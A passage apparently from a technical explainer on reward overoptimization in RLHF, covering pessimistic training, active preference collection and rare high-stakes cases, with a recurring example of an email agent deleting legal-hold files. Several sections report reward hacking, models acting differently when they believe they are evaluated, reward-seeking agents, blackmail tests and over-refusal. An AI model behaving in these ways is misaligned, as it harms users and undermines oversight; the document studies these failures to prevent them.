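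Reversing the order is valid only under certain conditions, and Huang and colleagues argue that language models do not meet them. In their example, the original version evaluates each policy under both reward models and, with $\beta = 0.1$, produces a policy that asks 97 percent of the time and deletes 1 percent. The reversed version chooses one reward model first. Because the two have the same loss and the same best score, it may choose the wrong one, and the resulting policy then deletes 60 percent of the time, the same as without pessimism. The imitation term does not help because the data contains no alerts or deletions, and the two possible policies give the recorded responses the same probabilities.

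If the average of the two reward models were also a candidate, the reversed version would choose it and return the same policy as the original. A set that contains such averages is called convex, and the reward functions that a fixed neural network can represent do not generally form a convex set. The counterexample uses only two reward models, so it shows that the guarantee can fail but does not show how often DPO+SFT fails in practice.

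For agents, pessimistic optimization can also assume the worst about how the environment responds to actions. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy against the worst reward and the worst environment model that roughly agree with the data. They prove that the trained policy can compete with any policy whose runs the data covers. They tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, not on language models.

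### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues propose a different change to DPO. DPO's implied reward is $\beta\log q$, where $q$ is the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. Their method, $\chi$PO, replaces the logarithm with a new link function:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\phi(q_\pi(y_w))-\phi(q_\pi(y_l))\big]\Big),\qquad \phi(q)=q+\log q$$

$\chi$PO also clips the difference in implied rewards to a fixed range. The extra $q$ corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.5$, making a response 400 times as probable requires an implied reward of about 3 under DPO and about 203 under $\chi$PO. If rewards range over $R$ points, the best policy under the combined penalty can multiply a response's probability by at most about $1+R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under KL alone. For $R=3$ and $\beta=0.5$, these limits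 are about 7 and 400.

In the earlier example, where the reward model mistakenly scored deleting 3 points above asking, deletion rose from 0.1 to 43 percent under the KL penalty with $\beta = 0.5$. Under the combined penalty with the same $\beta$, deletion reaches only 0.6 percent. But the policy also learns less from correct judgments, so the odds of asking over archiving rise to about 5:1 instead of 20:1. Doubling $\beta$ under the KL penalty does slightly worse on both counts, with about 3 percent deletions and odds of 4.5:1.

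The new penalty also works when the developer cannot tell which of the two reward models is right. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the wrong reward model, the policy asks 93 percent of the time and deletes 3 percent of the time. For a suitable $\beta$, $\chi$PO's loss relative to a policy with coverage coefficient $C$ is at most on the order of $\sqrt{C/n}$. The best $\beta$ depends on $C$ and is hard to choose from the data, although a default value gives a somewhat weaker guarantee for every policy at once. The bound also has a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range.

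In the experiment with Reddit summaries, the two methods performed about equally well at the standard setting, and $\chi$PO's advantage grew with longer training or a smaller $\beta$. The table shows win rates against the baseline.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | DPO | $\chi$PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

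$\chi$PO therefore made the choice of $\beta$ much less critical, but its best win rate was barely higher than DPO's.

### When another model generated the data

The guarantee for $\chi$PO assumes that the initial model generated the responses in the data. Rashidinejad and Tian drop this assumption and prove that $\chi$PO can then suffer from both types of reward hacking. In their Type I example, deletion is rare in the data but fairly common under the initial model. The chi-squared penalty compares the policy with the initial model, so it also fails to account for how rare deletion is in the data. The guarantee still holds under its assumption, but developers often break that assumption by training on public datasets of other models' responses.

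Their alternative, POWER, does not measure distance from the initial model at all. It starts from the same adversarial idea as DPO+SFT but replaces the KL penalty with weighted entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's probabilities are. With each response weighted by the inverse of its length $|y|$ in tokens, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi(y_w)+1}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi(y_l)+1}{|y_l|}\right]\right)-\eta\beta\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w)}{|y_w|}$$

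The last term trains the policy to imitate winning responses, as in DPO+SFT. In the Type I example, deletion wins one comparison and the other responses win all the rest, so making deletion more probable lowers the probability of all those other winners. With 1,000 comparisons, POWER finds the best policy for any $\eta$ above about 0.005.

POWER still fails the Type II example, and so does DPO+SFT. A good response that rarely wins gets little support from imitation, so pessimism may even make the problem worse. To address this, Rashidinejad and Tian let the labels change during training. Each label $l$ starts at 1, meaning full trust in the labeler, and moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way toward a value $\bar l$ at every step:

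$$l_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,l_t+\gamma\,\bar l_t$$

$\bar l$ is the label value at which the record would stop changing the policy. For a pair with only one judgment, it is the policy's estimate of the chance that the labeled winner is better. In the Type II example, the initial model gives the wrongly preferred response a 27 percent chance of being better than alerting the lawyers. The label moves toward 0.27, and the policy stays close to where it began. For pairs that appear often, the policy learns the labelers' preference before the labels have moved much.

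This protects the model's initial behavior from a contrary judgment, whether that judgment is mistaken or correct. If the initial model tends to delete the folder and the only relevant record correctly prefers asking, the label drifts in the same way. The method treats both cases alike because each has a single judgment that disagrees with the model. The proof also concerns a small set of responses that can appear many times. In text, almost every pair is unique, so what counts as a rare pair depends on how the network generalizes.

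Rashidinejad and Tian tested the combined method, POWER-DL, on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models in 2024. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, corrected for response length. In the first two columns, the preference data consisted of other models' responses. In the last two, the model being trained generated the responses, and a reward model chose the winners.

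| Method | HelpSteer2, other models | UltraFeedback, other models | HelpSteer2, own responses | UltraFeedback, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0% | 4.8% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 22.5% | 40.9% | 44.2% |
| DPO+SFT | 18.3% | 19.1% | 39.9% | 46.0% |
| $\chi$PO | 11.1% | 13.2% | 42.1% | 44.3% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 23.7% | 43.5% | 46.9% |
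| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 27.0% | 47.2% | 49.0% |

The results for $\chi$PO fit the theory. It did far worse than DPO on other models' responses and slightly better on the model's own. Adding the imitation term to DPO helped in only one of the four settings.

Whether pessimism explains POWER's success is less clear. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over a response's length. It has no pessimistic term, and Rashidinejad and Tian prove that it suffers from both types of reward hacking. Yet its win rate was higher than POWER's in one setting and nearly as high in another, so adjusting for length may account for much of POWER's gain. Win rates here measure the general quality of chat responses, which rare mistaken promotions barely affect.

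### Pessimism when choosing a response

Developers can also apply pessimism after training, in best-of-N sampling. As $N$ grows, the sample is more likely to include a good response but also one that the reward model overrates.

A simple safeguard is to score each response with an ensemble of reward models and use the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation. If five models score a deletion 3, 2, 0, $-1$ and $-4$, the average is 0 but the lowest score is $-4$. If all five make the same mistake and score it near 3, the ensemble offers no protection. According to Rashidinejad and Tian, ensembles can reduce reward hacking, but a 2023 study by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found them insufficient. Ensembles also require training and running several reward models.

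Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the chi-squared penalty instead. Their algorithm accepts or rejects sampled responses so that the final choice approximates the policy that penalty would produce. They prove that the algorithm's performance does not deteriorate beyond a certain point however large $N$ becomes, and found the same in tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

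They also prove a limit on what any such method can achieve. Suppose a reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is $\varepsilon$. For any algorithm that uses only this reward model and the reference policy, there is a case in which it falls short of some policy with coverage coefficient at most $C$ by at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$$

In the earlier example, with an error of 0.095 and a coefficient of 250, this is about 0.37 points of reward. Pessimism can keep a model from choosing an overrated response that is badly covered, but it cannot show which badly covered responses are good.

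Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that the chi-squared approach is too conservative in practice because it restricts the whole distribution of responses. Their method, caution, uses prediction error as the signal of novelty, but the small network $P$ learns to predict the reward model's internal features $T$ instead of a random network's output. The error then lowers each response's reward:

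$$r_{\text{caution}}(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2$$

Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor on the language model's own responses to GSM8K training problems, so they needed no new labels. On GSM8K test problems, the plain reward model's accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at $N=512$. With caution, accuracy at $N=512$ was 81.1 percent. The table also shows results on two harder benchmarks that were not used to train the predictor.

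| How the response was chosen from 512 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Predicting the reward model's features worked much better than predicting those of a random network. In a separate comparison on GSM8K with the same penalty weight, accuracy at $N=512$ was 81.0 percent with the reward model's features and 74.9 percent with the random network's. The predictor was also useful outside its training data, which is some evidence against the worry that uncertainty estimates always fail there.

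The last row of the table is less encouraging, because caution alone, which ignores the reward and picks the most typical response, worked better on the two unfamiliar benchmarks than any use of the reward model. Much of caution's benefit there came from limiting a bad reward model's influence. Picking the typical response works well for math problems when the model's usual answer is often right, but it would work poorly for the contracts request if the model usually tidies a folder without checking for legal notices.

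### The case for greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that pessimism may be unnecessary. Greedy sampling uses the best policy for the unadjusted reward estimate under a KL penalty, which is what ordinary RLHF tries to do. They prove that the number of comparisons it needs grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss, and that the data needs to cover only one policy. In their simulations, it performed about as well as more complicated methods.

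The proof relies on the KL penalty limiting how far the best policy can move from the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy for any reward model can raise or lower a response's reference probability by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. This bound holds for every policy that greedy sampling might choose.

This is consistent with the proof by Huang and colleagues that KL penalties are inadequate, because the two papers define success differently. Wu and colleagues measure reward minus the KL penalty, with $\beta$ fixed, while Huang and colleagues measure only the true reward. To get close to the highest true reward, a developer has to reduce $\beta$ as the data grows, which makes the limit $e^{1/\beta}$ rise very quickly. In the example with two reward models and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is about 22,000, which gives little protection when there are only 100 comparisons.

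A wide range of rewards has the same effect. If rewards range over $R$ points, the limit becomes $e^{R/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.5$, it is about 400 for a range of 3 and about 485 million for a range of 10. Greedy sampling may therefore be efficient for ordinary chat, where one response is only somewhat better than another, but the result is much weaker when the reward scale includes catastrophes.

The definition of success also matters if labelers' choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, for example if they prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$, and $c$ to $a$. The goal is then a policy that no rival beats, so the data has to show how that policy compares with its rivals. Huang and colleagues prove that coverage of one good policy cannot be enough in this case. Wu and colleagues still obtain a guarantee from single-policy coverage, but their KL penalty also keeps the rivals close to the reference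 policy.

### Untested in high-stakes situations

None of these experiments tested pessimism in rare, high-stakes situations. They used summaries, general chat, math and reasoning problems, and simulated robots. In most of them, a failure meant a worse answer, and the researchers reported averages over many ordinary prompts. A method could improve all of these averages and still let an email agent delete evidence once in 10,000 requests.

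The training guarantees limit only the average loss across prompts. Huang, Block and colleagues avoid this by analyzing each prompt separately, but their bound depends on the reward model's error on that prompt. If the preference data includes no inboxes with legal notices, for example, the developer has no human judgments from which to estimate the error on those prompts.

When the preference data lacks a whole situation, a pessimistic method may also have no covered response to prefer. If every response to a legal notice is equally uncertain, subtracting the same penalty from each leaves their order unchanged. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy would keep the model near its earlier behavior, which is safe only if that behavior was safe. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, the behavior models fell back on was unsafe.

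## Collecting new preference data where coverage is thin

Unlike pessimistic optimization, active data collection fills gaps in a dataset. Developers choose which situations and responses people judge next. They can sample fresh responses from the current model, pick the comparisons that should improve the reward model most, or write situations missing from the data.

### Sampling from the current model

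The simplest approach is to collect judgments in rounds, each time on responses from the latest policy. Kim and colleagues, who proved that this improves the coverage of responses, also worked out how many judgments it saves. They compare it with offline learning, in which every response comes from the initial policy:

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left(C\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon},\; \frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

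Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in the policy's parameters, $C$ is the initial coverage coefficient, and $R$ is the maximum distance between the initial policy and the best one. The formulas omit constants and some logarithms. The offline figure is a lower limit, because on the hardest problems no offline method can succeed with fewer judgments.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000, while $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ is only 4.6. If $R$ is 3 and $C$ is 400, about as large as $C$ can be for that $R$, offline learning needs about 4 million judgments. On-policy learning needs only about 2,300 to overcome the poor coverage, but the second term, which remains even when coverage is perfect, raises the total to 90,000. If $R$ is 7 and $C$ is 1.2 million, offline learning needs about 12 billion judgments and on-policy learning about 8 million.

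The saving comes from the later rounds. A policy at distance $r$ from the best one has a coefficient of at most $e^{2r}$, which is about 400 at a distance of 3, 7 at a distance of 1, and 1.2 at a distance of 0.1. Each new judgment is therefore more informative once the first round has brought the policy closer. There is no saving in the first round, where both kinds of learning need about $C$ judgments before they make progress, because a response has to appear in a sample before anyone can judge it.

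On-policy sampling is good at exposing overrated responses. In the earlier example, a mistake in the reward model raised deletion from 0.1 to 43 percent of responses. The share of new comparisons that pair a deletion with a different action would therefore rise from 0.2 to 49 percent, so labelers would soon correct the mistake, provided the agent works on a copy of the mailbox.

A reward model's errors are harder to correct when it underrates a response than when it overrates one. If the model wrongly scores alerting the lawyers 3 points below asking, training with $\beta = 0.5$ cuts the odds of alerting over asking by a factor of about 400. Labelers then see fewer alerts in the next round, so they have fewer chances to correct the score. The proof by Kim and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring enough judgments in every round.

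In a test on Reddit summaries, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO that reused the first round's judgments soon leveled off and got worse. With an 8-billion-parameter chat model, three on-policy rounds raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 32.0 to 45.4 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for offline DPO. A reward model supplied the judgments in both tests. The on-policy runs also used new judgments in every round, so part of their advantage may come from having more data.

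Repeated rounds can also weaken the KL penalty without anyone intending it. If each round penalizes distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original one, five rounds with $\beta = 0.5$ and an unchanged reward model produce the same policy as one round with $\beta = 0.1$. Kim and colleagues found that an algorithm of this kind started to get worse after its third round.

Because the distribution of prompts stays fixed, on-policy sampling can find missing responses but not missing situations.

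### Choosing the most useful comparisons

A developer can also choose more carefully among responses that already exist. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) does this in a loop. For each batch of prompts, 30 open models each write a response. An ensemble of small reward models scores every response, with the average as the estimate and the spread as the uncertainty. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses, and a judge compares them. The ensemble then trains on all the judgments so far before the next batch.

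An older method called InfoMax follows the obvious selection rule, which is to pick the pair of responses whose comparison has the most uncertain outcome. For each pair, it computes the highest and lowest plausible probability that one response beats the other, then chooses the pair with the widest range. Another older method, double Thompson sampling (DTS), draws plausible rewards at random and picks two responses that score highest.

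Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules for finding pairs of responses that differ widely in quality instead. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) also draws plausible rewards at random, but pairs a response that ranks highest with one that ranks lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, using the most favorable estimate for one response and the least favorable for the other.

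The table shows the gains, in percentage points, from training the same 8-billion-parameter model on the data each rule selected. The third column gives the average gain across four benchmarks for a model fine-tuned with DPO, and the fourth gives the gain on RewardBench 2 for a reward model. The "best and worst of 30" rule requires judging every response.

| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
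|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Best and worst of 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

With the two new rules, models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons did better than models fine-tuned on 60,000 chosen at random or by the older rules. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full dataset without active selection.

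For fine-tuning, choosing the most uncertain pair of answers gave worse results than choosing a pair at random. It was slightly better for reward models, but the difference was within the margin of error. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that comparing a strong answer with a weak one gives a clearer signal than comparing two similar answers.

The contracts request shows another difference between the rules. Suppose the ensemble scores archiving 0, asking 1.5 and deleting 0.5, and these scores could be off by up to 0.2 for archiving and asking but 2.5 for deleting. Both rules would have someone judge a deletion, but InfoMax would compare it with archiving and DeltaUCB would compare it with asking.

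Now suppose that every model in the ensemble makes the same mistake and scores deleting 4.5, with an apparent accuracy of 0.2. InfoMax compares asking with archiving, because more data on deletion seems to offer little new information. DeltaUCB compares deleting with archiving, because the ensemble predicts that deletion will win easily, and the judge's verdict would expose the error. For high-stakes situations, a developer should therefore have people check the responses that the reward model confidently rates highest as well as those it is unsure about.

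No rule can select a deletion if none of the 30 models produced one. The loop also takes its prompts as given and collects one comparison for each, and Melikidze and colleagues leave the choice of prompts to future work. A language model did all the judging, so the experiments do not show whether the same rules work as well with human judges.

A developer who extends the loop to prompts would need to consider harm as well as uncertainty. Reward models may be very unsure which of two limericks is funnier, so a rule based only on uncertainty could use most of the budget on limericks. Multiplying uncertainty by the estimated harm from an error would direct more judgments to inboxes with legal notices, if the pool contains any.

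### Planning comparisons before labeling

When the relevant features are known, a developer can choose which comparisons to label before collecting any labels. This is called optimal design, and it usually aims to minimize the largest feature-covariance norm.

In the earlier two-feature example, the norm for deleting fell from about 10 to 3.2 when a tenth of the records compared sending an email with saving it as a draft and the rest compared asking with archiving. Splitting the records evenly between the two comparisons reduces it to 2.0, the lowest value any mix of them can reach.

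Kim and colleagues combine such a design with on-policy sampling. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from the design, which the developer can compute before training starts. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of judgments grows as $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features, and no longer depends on the coverage coefficient $C$.

The guarantee weakens as the number of features, $d$, grows. If the features are the 4,096 numbers in the last hidden layer of a language model and $R$ is 3, $dR^2$ is about 37,000, so the guarantee improves on the offline one only if $C$ is roughly 37,000 or more. The design can give some prompts more weight than others, but it can only use prompts in the given set. It also has to consider every possible response to each prompt, which is impractical for free text.

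### Constructing the missing situations

A developer can add new situations by asking people to judge behavior that has never happened. Siddharth Reddy and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). Their method learns a simulator from recorded behavior, then searches it for episodes worth judging, including those that the reward model scores very high or very low, those on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, and those unlike any judged before.

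The people judging the episodes can see an agent do something dangerous without anyone being harmed. Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game. The method's reward models transferred better to new starting conditions than those from earlier methods. Matthew Rahtz and colleagues later used it with human contractors in a 3D world, where an agent had to collect objects. Their agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

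A simulator trained on ordinary inboxes is unlikely to produce a legal notice, but people can look for such cases deliberately. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, treated any story continuation in which someone gets hurt as a stand-in for a catastrophe. They trained a classifier to reject these continuations, paid contractors to find ones it missed, and added those to the training data.

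Even the first classifier cut the share of injurious continuations on ordinary prompts from about 2.4 to 0.003 percent, close to the lowest measurable rate. But contractors with a search tool could still find a failure in 13 minutes on average, and those without it in 20. After adversarial training, these times rose to 26 and 44 minutes, while accuracy on ordinary prompts did not change. The extra data made failures harder to find but did not eliminate them. A test on random prompts would have missed both the remaining failures and the improvement.

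Language models can now write situations in bulk, and Anthropic has used them to write tens of thousands of ethical dilemmas for its agents. For the email agent, a developer could start from the 40 combinations of actions and conditions in the earlier audit. A language model could write 25 inboxes for each combination, with realistic tool results, giving 1,000 situations. The developer would then sample several responses to each situation and add the worst action that the tools allow, in case the agent never produces it.

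Each dangerous inbox also needs a harmless counterpart. If every inbox in the new data contains a legal notice and the response that asks is always preferred, the comparisons fit "always ask" as well as they fit "respect legal holds". A second version of the inbox, in which the lawyers say the hold has ended, distinguishes between these rules. Without it, the agent may become cautious about every folder, much as models trained on Anthropic's HH dataset refused many safe requests.

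### How many examples it takes

A few such examples can make a large difference. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the agent learned to run right. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who described the case in 2022, found that the agent missed the coin much less often when they placed it at random positions in a few percent of the training levels.

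The number of examples needed depends on what training optimizes. Suppose an agent that always runs to the right loses one point in each level where the coin is elsewhere, and nothing in the others. If the coin is elsewhere in one level in 1,000, the agent loses 0.001 points on average. Training that stops within 0.01 points of the best average may never correct the mistake.

Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied an alternative in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Minimax regret training tries to minimize the agent's largest regret, meaning its loss compared with the best policy for the same level. A policy that always runs right loses a full point in its worst level, however rare that level is, so it cannot have a largest regret within 0.01 points of the smallest achievable. They proved a general version of this result. In grid-world experiments, methods that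 concentrated training on levels with high estimated regret were more robust than methods that sampled levels at random, though they did not always find the intended goal.

Those methods could compute the true reward in every level they tried, but a developer using preference data is still trying to learn the reward. If the reward model scores deletion highest, the measured regret is zero when the agent deletes the folder, so a search for high regret would miss that inbox. The method can give more weight to rare situations only after people have judged them.

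### Dividing the budget

Once a developer has both everyday and high-stakes situations, the next decision is how many comparisons to collect in each class. As before, let $p_k$ be the share of requests in class $k$ and $c_k$ the harm from an error. Suppose the error rate after $m_k$ comparisons is $1/\sqrt{m_k}$, and that comparisons in one class teach the model nothing about another. With $M$ comparisons in total, the developer wants to minimize

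$$\sum_k \frac{p_k c_k}{\sqrt{m_k}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k m_k = M$$

At the best division, moving one comparison from any class to any other gains nothing. The benefit of one more comparison in class $k$ is $p_k c_k / (2 m_k^{3/2})$, so this quantity has to be equal in all classes, which gives

$$m_k \propto (p_k c_k)^{2/3}$$

In the earlier example, one in a million requests belongs to the rare class, and an error there does a million times the usual harm. Frequency times harm is 1 for the rare class and almost exactly 1 for everything else, so the two groups should each get half of the comparisons. The table shows what happens with a million comparisons.

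| Share spent on the rare class | Everyday error rate | Rare-class error rate | Expected harm per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million (random sampling) | 0.10% | 100% | 1.001 |
| 1% | 0.10% | 1.0% | 0.011 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.32% | 0.0042 |
| 50% | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.0028 |
| 90% | 0.32% | 0.11% | 0.0042 |

An even split reduces expected harm by a factor of about 350 and raises the everyday error rate only from 0.10 to 0.14 percent. The exact split matters much less than departing from random sampling. Allocating just 1 percent to the rare class achieves most of the reduction, which helps because nobody can estimate $p_k$ and $c_k$ precisely.

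High-stakes judgments may also cost more. If a comparison in class $k$ costs $a_k$, the same argument gives $m_k \propto (p_k c_k/a_k)^{2/3}$. If a lawyer's judgment costs 20 times as much as an everyday one, the developer should buy about one legal judgment for every seven everyday ones, and the legal judgments would take 73 percent of the budget.

The weakest part of the rule is its assumption that data from one class doesn't improve the reward model on another. This assumption matters most when the rare class contains many kinds of situation. If it contains 1,000 equally common kinds, and comparisons from one kind don't improve the model on the others, each kind gets only about 900 of the million comparisons, and the lowest achievable harm rises from 0.0028 to 0.036. If the kinds share a feature such as irreversibility, comparisons from a few may be enough for the rest. Anthropic's results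 with ethical advice suggest that such transfer can be large. A developer can measure this transfer by leaving some kinds out of the new data and testing the reward model on them.

### Difficult judgments and artificial scenarios

The rule also assumes that more judgments always reduce error. But on hard cases, labelers may all make the same mistake, for example when they cannot see what a response will do. If this shared mistake leaves a 5 percent error rate in the rare class no matter how many comparisons the developer collects, it adds 0.05 to expected harm, about 18 times the 0.0028 that remains after an even split. Halving the shared error would then reduce harm about 30 times as much as doubling the budget.

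Labelers can avoid some of these mistakes more easily when the situation is constructed. Whoever writes the inbox knows where the legal notice is and can show it to the labelers, along with the consequences of each response, even if the agent has to find the notice among hundreds of messages. This doesn't help when the experts disagree, for example about whether a legal hold covers drafts. More labels would then estimate the majority view more precisely, but that view may still be wrong.

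Another objection is that a model may recognize constructed situations as artificial and learn to ask first only in inboxes that look like tests. Even a model that recognizes a test may behave badly in it. OpenAI describes how a model can correctly identify an alignment evaluation but wrongly conclude that it rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. Late in training focused on capabilities, some models' reasoning about evaluations became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being evaluated.

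To make constructed inboxes harder for the agent to recognize, a developer can start from real inboxes, with their owners' consent, and change only the detail that matters. The developer can also train a classifier to distinguish the constructed inboxes from real ones. If the classifier succeeds easily, the agent could use the same cues. A failure is only weak evidence that the agent can't tell them apart, because a frontier model may detect cues that a small classifier misses.

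### Varied training and reward-seeking

A newer objection to variety itself involves reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. A reward-seeking model can behave well in training. It may decline to cheat on a coding task because it expects a grader to notice. An email agent might likewise keep the contracts because it expects someone to check, but delete them when it believes nobody will.

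Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Adding 1,000 constructed situations to the email agent's training would make it more varied.

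An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, explains the mechanism with a toy model. A skill that works in only one environment improves mainly when the model trains there, while training in any environment can strengthen reward-seeking. Suppose 100 training updates are divided equally among the environments. Each update strengthens the local skill in its own environment by 1 unit. It also strengthens reward-seeking by 1 unit in that environment and by 0.1 units in every other environment. With two environments, each local skill reaches 50 and reward-seeking reaches 55 in each environment. With 100 environments, each local skill reaches 1 and reward-seeking reaches 10.9.

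This result assumes that reward-seeking gives the model an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do, as in the post's simulations. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not help a model that does think about reward. The post cautions against taking the details too seriously and calls for experiments on small models.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides some evidence that training can strengthen traits nobody chose to reward. In one experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a second trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. The trait could not spread if no available action displayed it.

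Evidence that ordinary training produces reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained each version on invented documents saying that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but did not find the effect. Both studies compared different amounts of training, not variety, so neither tests the prediction that matters here.

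The same mechanism should also favor good habits that work everywhere. Checking whether an action is reversible is useful for email, databases and payments, so varied training could strengthen that habit as much as reward-seeking. Which one it strengthens more probably depends on how well informed the labelers' judgments are. If labelers miss the legal notice, an agent that thinks about what they will see gets more reward than one that thinks about the lawyers. Reward-seeking loses that advantage if labelers know all the facts, because both agents then get the same reward.

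The objection also applies less to reward-model training than to policy training. A developer can add 1,000 varied situations to the comparisons without giving the policy 1,000 new environments to practice in, though the policy may learn less about how to act in those situations. To find out whether variety is a problem, the developer could train two copies of the agent with the same computing budget, one on ten kinds of constructed situation and the other on 1,000. Both copies could then take the test that Højmark and colleagues used.

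## When to optimize pessimistically and when to collect data

Pessimistic optimization uses the data a developer already has, while data collection adds more. Which is more useful depends partly on the cause of overoptimization. Only new data can help if the existing data lack the information needed to find a good policy, but a better algorithm can solve the problem if current methods use that information badly. Huang and colleagues raise both possibilities and suspect the algorithms, based on the theory of offline reinforcement learning.

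Their example with two reward models has both problems. The 100 comparisons include no alerts to the lawyers and no deletions, and the developer has picked the wrong reward model. The table shows average true rewards, with $\beta = 0.1$ for the two trained policies.

| Policy | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| Trained with a KL penalty | 0.20 |
| Trained with the $\chi$PO penalty | 0.47 |
| Always ask | 0.50 |
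| Always alert the lawyers | 1.00 |

Changing the penalty adds 0.27 without any new data, which nearly matches asking. No change of method can get from 0.5 to 1 with these records, because they fit equally well whether the best response is to alert the lawyers or to delete the folder. Leaving out constants, the guarantee for $\chi$PO limits the loss relative to a given policy to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is that policy's coverage coefficient and $n$ is the number of comparisons. After 100 comparisons, the limit is 0.14 relative to always asking ($C = 2$) and 1.4 relative to always alerting ($C = 200$), which is more than the whole range of rewards.

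A little well-chosen data would close the gap. Labelers prefer alerting to deleting 73 percent of the time, so if the developer collected eleven comparisons of the two, a majority would favor alerting about 95 percent of the time. But the developer has to think of comparing them, because only about one in 50 ordinary comparisons includes either response.

### What pessimism falls back on

A pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered responses. Instead, it falls back on what the reference policy already does if the method penalizes distance from that policy, or on the best response that the data covers well if the method penalizes a lack of data.

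If the reference policy generated the data, Huang and colleagues' guarantee also ensures that the trained policy is never much worse than the reference policy. This protection can disappear if another model generated the data. Rashidinejad and Tian point out that pessimistic methods from offline reinforcement learning usually ignore the initial model. If the initial model alerts the lawyers but the dataset contains only archiving and deleting, such a method may teach it to archive.

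*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies the choice of fallback in a simple setting, with one situation and average rewards between 0 and 1. It scores each response by its average recorded reward plus $\alpha/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of records of that response. The choice is pessimistic when $\alpha$ is negative and optimistic when $\alpha$ is positive.

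Suppose archiving has an average reward of 0.2 over 10,000 records, and asking has an average of 0.6 over four. With $\alpha=-1$, archiving scores 0.19 and asking scores 0.1, so the pessimistic choice is to archive. With $\alpha$ at 0 or 1, asking scores higher. But if the response with four records were deletion instead of asking, and its 0.6 average were a fluke, pessimism would have prevented a serious mistake.

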